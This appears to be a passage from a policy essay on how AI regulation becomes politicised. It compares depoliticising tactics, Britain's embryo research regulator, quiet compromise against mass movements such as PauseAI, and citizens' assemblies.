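The test ranks messages against one another but does not show that any of them would make people act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. Two of the researchers work at Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. Three messages also can't represent everything one might say about a catastrophe. The fieldwork came before the break-ins of 2026, which gave campaigners more concrete stories to tell.

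Trippenbach and colleagues argue that after several teenagers who had talked at length with chatbots killed themselves, legislators could have required safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. An agency with those tools could later use them to address the risk of biological weapons. They compare this with environmental policy, where worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda.

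They admit that it might not happen and that campaigns could stall at age limits for chatbots. California's experience gives some reason for that worry. Two weeks after signing SB 53 in 2025, Governor Newsom signed a separate law on companion chatbots. It requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders to children that they are talking to a machine, but it did not create a general testing body.

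Trippenbach and colleagues also claim that strong rules require mobilising people around everyday harms. SB 53 is evidence against this, at least for modest rules, because it passed without a mass movement. A requirement for approval before release might well need one.

### How to tell whether concern carries over

There is little available evidence that worry about one AI harm builds support for rules on another. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to local data centres grew much more than demand for AI regulation. If concern carried over easily, the two would probably have grown together. The order of events doesn't support this link either, since New York passed its frontier law before its data centre moratorium, and Illinois passed its law months before its local votes.

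Europe's GDPR is a better precedent, because anger about government spying helped to pass its rules for companies. But the European Commission had already drafted the law, and the same technology companies were involved in the disputes over spying and over data protection. Public concern may move to a new target mainly when someone has already drafted a suitable bill.

An experiment could test whether concern about other AI issues increases or reduces concern about catastrophic risk. Researchers would randomly assign people to read an article about data centres and electricity bills, one about chatbots and children, or one about something unrelated. A week later they would invite everyone to write to a legislator in support of testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. Suppose 10% of those who read the unrelated article wrote. If 14% of those who read about data centres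 did, their concern about data centres would have carried over to weapons. If only 6% did, it would have crowded out concern about weapons.

Legislators' behaviour would be even stronger evidence. Researchers could compare legislators whose districts had a data centre dispute with others from the same party in similar districts without one, and count how many in each group sponsored bills on testing frontier models before and after the dispute. Ohio would be a good place to start because it held more of the November votes than any other state and had no frontier AI law of its own.

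## Ways of managing politicisation, and the democratic objection to them

Politicians, officials and campaigners have some control over how politicised an issue becomes. They can move a decision to a less public setting, or encourage a dispute that helps them. An old objection to the less public methods is that people are less likely to accept a rule they had no chance to argue about first.

### Three tactics of depoliticisation

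Depoliticisation means moving a decision out of party and public dispute. *Depoliticisation* (Flinders and Buller, 2006) sorts the methods into three tactics, which rely on institutions, rules and persuasion. Under all three, the decision still has winners and losers, but the minister can say that she does not control it.

The institutional tactic is to give the decision to a body at arm's length from government, as Britain did in 1997 when it let the Bank of England set interest rates. In AI, the national safety institutes are an example. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, called them the main success of the first two years of safety policy. They built up expertise and met little resistance, because founding an institute obliges no company to do anything. Leicht also warned that an institute was vulnerable if it was tied to a more contentious policy, as the American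 one was to Biden's executive order. Trump took office seven weeks after Leicht's warning, and the institute outlasted the order, though with a new name and narrower work.

A government can use rules to limit its own later choices. Britain did this in 1990 by joining the European exchange rate mechanism, which committed it to keeping the pound within a fixed range against other currencies. Similarly, the EU set the date in the AI Act when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models would begin. When they began in August 2026, nobody had to decide whether the timing would antagonise the US government. But such a rule lasts only while the government is willing to accept the consequences of keeping it. Britain left the exchange rate mechanism in September 1992, on the day it announced interest rates of 15% to defend the pound, and the EU moved several other dates in the AI Act before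 they arrived.

The third tactic is to persuade people that there is no real choice. Governments in the 1990s often said that globalisation left them unable to raise taxes or protect jobs. In AI, the race with China serves the same purpose. If "whoever wins AI wins", as Trump put it, then light regulation is necessary and there is little point in debating it.

Safety advocates have tried persuasion too, by talking about "AI security" in the hope that Republicans would find it easier to support. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, doubts that this works, because legislators will notice the same people making the same proposals under a new name. On this view, advocates would also have to give up some of their demands.

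### How EU bodies dampen disputes or use them

Research on the EU shows that officials choose between calming a dispute and joining it. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh argue in *EU Actors Under Pressure* that EU bodies want above all to preserve the EU and their own powers. These bodies try acting politically in the open if national politicians and the public will accept it, and otherwise try to return to working out of public view.

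The studies edited by Bressanelli and colleagues include two different responses to political pressure. The EU's Court of Justice restrained itself when its authority was under heavy attack. The European Central Bank, facing hostility in member states, began to speak publicly about more than monetary policy. Bressanelli and colleagues conclude that public disagreement can enable as well as constrain, which directly challenges Hooghe and Marks.

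Schimmelfennig (2019) points out in *Getting around no* that governments still have options after losing a referendum. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. The other governments let Denmark opt out of parts of it, including the common currency, and Danish voters approved the treaty the following year.

*Reacting to the politicization of trade policy* (Dür, Hamilton and De Bièvre, 2023) classifies such responses by whether a person or group sides with a policy's critics and how active that person or group is. The last column of the table applies these categories to American AI politics.

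| Strategy | Side taken | Activity | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | Against the critics | Low | Leading the Future puts its money into safe seats in autumn 2026 |
| Confronting | Against the critics | High | The same group spends more than $8 million against Alex Bores |
| Free riding | With the critics | Low | Senators who had stayed out of the fight vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws |
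| Bandwagoning | With the critics | High | Mike Rogers calls for slower AI development during a Senate campaign |

Dodging can work because it is hard to keep people angry for long. Dür and colleagues note that a company that would gain from a trade deal may keep quiet about it, since a boycott could cost it more than the deal is worth.

A government can also act before a dispute starts. In 2019 the EU adopted a system for checking whether foreign investments threaten security. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed, even though there had been mass protests against trade deals only three years earlier. *Pre-emptive Depoliticization* (Vlasiuk Nibe, Meunier and Roederer-Rynning, 2022), based on interviews with people involved, attributes this mostly to the Commission, which shortened the process, kept the number of participants small and justified its choices in legal terms.

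The Commission also asked for very little power. It can give an opinion on an investment, but the national government decides and can ignore the opinion. Vlasiuk Nibe and colleagues expected the gaps in the system to cause problems and lead to stronger rules later, and in 2024 the Commission did propose a stricter version. An AI law passed this way might look like Klobuchar and Thune's narrow bill on testing and reporting, with any power to block a release left for later. This approach would be a poor choice for anyone who expects dangerous models within two years, because that power could come too late.

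### How Britain got an embryo regulator

British embryo research is the best example of an open controversy that led to a lasting expert regulator. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* records that the committee took evidence from around 300 expert individuals and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public. The committee never published this evidence or showed how it affected the conclusions.

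The Warnock report of July 1984 recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new authority. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains that at about 14 days the primitive streak appears, marking the start of the brain and spinal cord, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee admitted that no stage of development mattered more than the others. It chose a line anyway because "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

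Most members of Parliament who spoke about the report that autumn opposed embryo research, and one lord called it murder "in a moral sense". In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban creating or using human embryos except to help a particular woman become pregnant. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available for it.

Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, used archives and parliamentary records to reconstruct the scientists' response. Johnson had been one of the campaigning scientists, so the account comes partly from the winning side. The Medical Research Council, which funded much of the work, decided to keep a low profile and explore voluntary licensing. Three Cambridge researchers whose project Powell's bill might have made illegal instead wrote to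 newspapers and members of Parliament. After the vote, the council assigned one of its staff to the campaign.

The campaigners found a weakness in Powell's position. He approved of preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), which tests an embryo for inherited disease before it is placed in the womb, but his bill might outlaw the research needed to develop it. Some of his allies would not accept any procedure that discarded embryos, and at least one anti-abortion group withdrew its support. In an April 1985 poll, 32% supported embryo research, but 51% did when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. By January 1988, the campaign's briefing for members of Parliament had five lines on infertility and 28 on preventing disability.

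Theodosiou and Johnson argue that politics also changed the science. Almost nobody had tried to develop PGD for humans until Powell's side demanded to see the projects that a ban would stop. Robert Winston's team announced the first pregnancies after PGD in April 1990, five days before the decisive Commons vote. Winston thought the news had changed opinion decisively. It may have won some votes, but the House of Lords had already backed research by 234 to 80 in February.

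Meanwhile, the scientists had shown how the research could be regulated. In 1985 medical bodies set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. According to *Species Choice and Model Use*, applicants had to explain why they could not use another species and name a clinical problem the work might help to solve. Legislators who doubted that anyone could supervise this research were able to observe the scheme for five years.

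The government's bill contained two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and one permitting it under licence. Parties did not tell their members how to vote, and the Commons chose to permit research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Within that limit, the new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) decides which projects may go ahead. *The embryo as moral work object* describes the creation of the HFEA as crucial to passing the Act because it made scientists accountable to the public.

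The arrangement has lasted. Parliament extended it to stem cell research in 2001 and revised the Act in 2008, and a later government dropped its plan to abolish the HFEA. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* notes that almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research now has a version of the limit.

The limit is becoming outdated. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that in 2016 a British team learned to grow embryos for nearly two weeks and had to stop because of the law. The HFEA proposed a 28-day limit in 2024, but only Parliament can change the law.

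### Why American policy kept changing

An American government board had proposed the 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock, and a second expert panel supported it in 1994. Congress never made it law, and American politicians argued instead about federal funding. Since 1996, Congress has added a clause to its yearly spending bills that bans federal funding for research that destroys embryos.

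The clause left open whether the government could fund work on stem cells that others had already taken from embryos, so presidents decided. In August 2001 George W. Bush limited funding to cell lines that already existed. In 2006 and 2007 he vetoed bills to widen that funding. Barack Obama removed the restriction in March 2009. The next year a judge halted the funding for a few weeks. Privately funded laboratories faced no national time limit under any of these presidents.

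| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the policy | One Act of Parliament | A yearly spending clause and presidential decisions |
| What it covers | All research on human embryos | Federally funded research |
| National time limit | 14 days, with criminal penalties | None |
| Votes in the legislature | Free votes | Most Democrats for wider funding, most Republicans against |
| Who approves a project | HFEA | Federal funders, for the work they pay for |

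Three features of the British law probably helped it last. Parliament decided the moral question, so opponents could not accuse the experts of imposing an answer. MPs had free votes, so party supporters had no party position to follow. And experts had discretion within the limits Parliament set, so a new technique did not usually need a new vote.

These features may also result from how political parties treat abortion. British parties treat it as a matter of individual conscience, while American parties had taken opposite sides on it by the time the stem cell dispute began. A free vote is much easier to arrange when no party has built its identity on the issue. American AI policy in 2026 was closer to the British situation, since each party was divided over AI.

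A British-style AI law would need a limit that people outside the field could understand. Anyone can count days or computing operations, but the number of operations is only loosely related to danger. Congress could instead ban the release of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon, and let an agency decide how to test for that. Legislators would then vote on which risk is unacceptable, and the agency could improve the tests without new legislation. The agency would still have to decide what "substantial" means, so the limit would be less clear than Warnock's 14 days.

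### Quiet compromise or a mass movement

AI safety advocates disagree about whether to seek this kind of public fight. Leicht, who argues that public attention makes policy less precise, wants to settle rules for frontier AI before the fight begins. PauseAI and similar groups want a mass movement.

Leicht thinks that both industry and safety groups have enough money to keep the issue quiet for a while. Politicians who have not yet taken up AI have little at stake in it, so donors could encourage them to campaign on other subjects while legislators work out a compromise. Leicht would also have senior officials negotiate international agreements quietly, and regards a popular movement for a pause as doomed, because a treaty on AI would need complicated bargaining, which is hard to do while meeting the movement's demands.

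PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can make them safe. The best argument for its approach is that only voters can give developers and governments a strong reason to stop. Each developer fears that its rivals will continue if it stops, each government fears the same about other governments, and experts who rely on access to either have reasons to ask for little. A movement also takes years to build, so campaigners can't wait for a disaster before they start.

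Supporters of a pause can reply that a precise rule requires precise knowledge. If nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is, a simple stop may fit the risk better than a threshold that only looks exact. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause with a clear condition for ending it. It is weaker for a long pause, because officials would still have to decide which systems the pause covers and when developers have met the condition.

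Leicht responds to the point about incentives by arguing that companies should fear the consequences of refusing to compromise. They might gain a few months without regulation and then face much worse rules from angry populists. Leicht also thinks the comparison with small charities fighting tobacco companies is outdated, since safety groups now have money and access to legislators.

But this threat is believable only if somebody is building the movement. In the terms of Dür and colleagues, the quiet negotiators would be free riding on the noisy ones. Leicht's own earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, raises another difficulty. It argues that quiet deals between the parties work only for policies that carry little political risk, because otherwise one party can publicise the deal and attack it. It also argues that many AI safety rules carry a lot of political risk. By that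 reasoning, a duty to report incidents could pass quietly, but a power to block a model's release probably could not.

British embryo research gives some support to both sides. Scientists had a strong reason to accept a regulator once the Commons had voted to ban their work, which fits Leicht's idea of using a populist threat to obtain a compromise. However, they then won by campaigning in public for five years, and the Medical Research Council did not keep its low profile after Powell's vote.

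Some evidence suggests that radical campaigners can increase support for moderate ones. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed British adults before and after the protests and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The effect was small, and greater support for a charity may not lead to new laws. Public attention can also draw in people whom no organisation controls. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* mentions two attacks on Sam Altman in one month of 2026, and predicts that public pressure will mostly make politicians follow the public mood.

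### The democratic objection

Even if quiet compromise produced better rules, it might be wrong, or it might fail later because the public had not consented to it. Peter Mair explained hostility to the EU by arguing that people attack a system when they have no way to oppose its policies. The same could happen with AI. Suppose both American parties agreed to leave frontier AI to an agency. A voter who thought the agency too lenient could not change it by voting for either party, and might turn to a candidate who promised to abolish it.

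Colin Hay's *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) adds that when ministers justify delegation by saying that a decision is too important to leave to politicians, voters may reasonably conclude that politicians are untrustworthy. Voters then trust them less on everything else, which becomes a reason to delegate more.

Daniele Caramani (2017) found that populism and technocracy are alike in some ways. Populists believe that the people have a single will, and technocrats believe that a problem has a single best solution. Neither group sees much need for parties that represent different interests and argue in public. On this view, populism and technocracy can strengthen each other while the parties between them weaken. Schmidt (2019), in *Politicization in the EU*, describes a similar pattern in Europe, where "policy without politics" in Brussels came to face "politics against policy" in the member states.

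The evidence that delegation causes populism is weaker than the theory. Independent central banks and food agencies exist in many countries where populists do badly. In a survey of nine European democracies, Caramani and Eri Bertsou found a substantial group of citizens who want experts to have more power. The objection is also stronger when experts decide how much risk is acceptable than when they decide how to measure that risk.

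Leicht takes the objection seriously and replies that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term, after which voters can judge the results. Edmund Burke defended the same idea to the voters of Bristol in 1774, when he told them that he owed them his judgement as well as his work. (They judged him six years later, and he gave up the contest when he saw that he would lose.)

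For this to work, voters have to be able to find out what their representatives did. The moratorium on state AI laws failed that test in May 2025, when the House passed it and hardly anyone noticed. California's SB 53 met it much better, because its author and the governor both put their names to the bill and the text was public for months. Leicht's proposal to spend money on keeping AI out of campaigns is also hard to reconcile with the promise of later judgement, since voters do most of their judging during campaigns.

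Voters must also be able to reverse the decision. They can ask a new Congress to amend a testing law, but a ten-year ban on state laws would outlast several elections, and no later vote can undo a catastrophe that a weak law failed to prevent. Leicht's answer is therefore fairly good for a modest law that Congress must review after two or three years, but poor for a permanent settlement between companies and safety groups.

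### Asking a small public to think about it

A possible compromise is a citizens' assembly or jury, in which a small, randomly chosen group of citizens is given time and expert evidence and asked for recommendations. People who know little about AI can then learn enough to say which risks they would accept, without political parties telling them what to think.

In 2019 British researchers held two citizens' juries on AI, with 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester. Over five days, the jurors considered whether an AI system should be more accurate or better able to explain its decisions in stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice. They mostly preferred accuracy in the two medical cases, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, used these findings in non-binding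 guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It advised organisations to fit their explanations to the context.

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss fraud and false information online, including advertisements with AI-made videos of celebrities. About 450 took part in small online groups. Large majorities wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, and in July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring this. Officials present the law as a result of the discussions, but they had already been working on fraud and no party wanted to defend the fake celebrity advertisements, so the law might well have passed anyway.

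Belgium randomly selected 60 citizens to discuss the future of AI in the EU over three weekends in early 2024. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, before the panel had finished, so its recommendations came too late to change the law.

Anthropic has also acted on public input. In 2023 it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic already used. A small model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests and performed about as well otherwise. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to those for its Claude 3 models. But participants mostly voted on short statements online rather than spending days questioning experts, and the company was free to ignore the results.

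None of these groups had to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept from a frontier model. The HFEA has handled a comparable question. In 2012 it held public workshops and a consultation on letting doctors use part of a donor's egg to prevent inherited disease, and reported broad support. Parliament approved the technique in 2015 on a free vote, by 382 to 128. Legislators were waiting for advice on a specific proposal, and the HFEA would have to apply whatever they decided.

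A citizens' assembly on AI could give 100 randomly chosen citizens several weekends to hear from developers, critics and biologists. They would then recommend how much extra help a model could give someone making a biological weapon before its release should be blocked. Congress would promise beforehand to vote on the recommendation within six months. To find out whether the assembly made the rule more acceptable, researchers could tell half of a survey sample that citizens had recommended the limit and the other half that an agency had, then compare support for it within each party.
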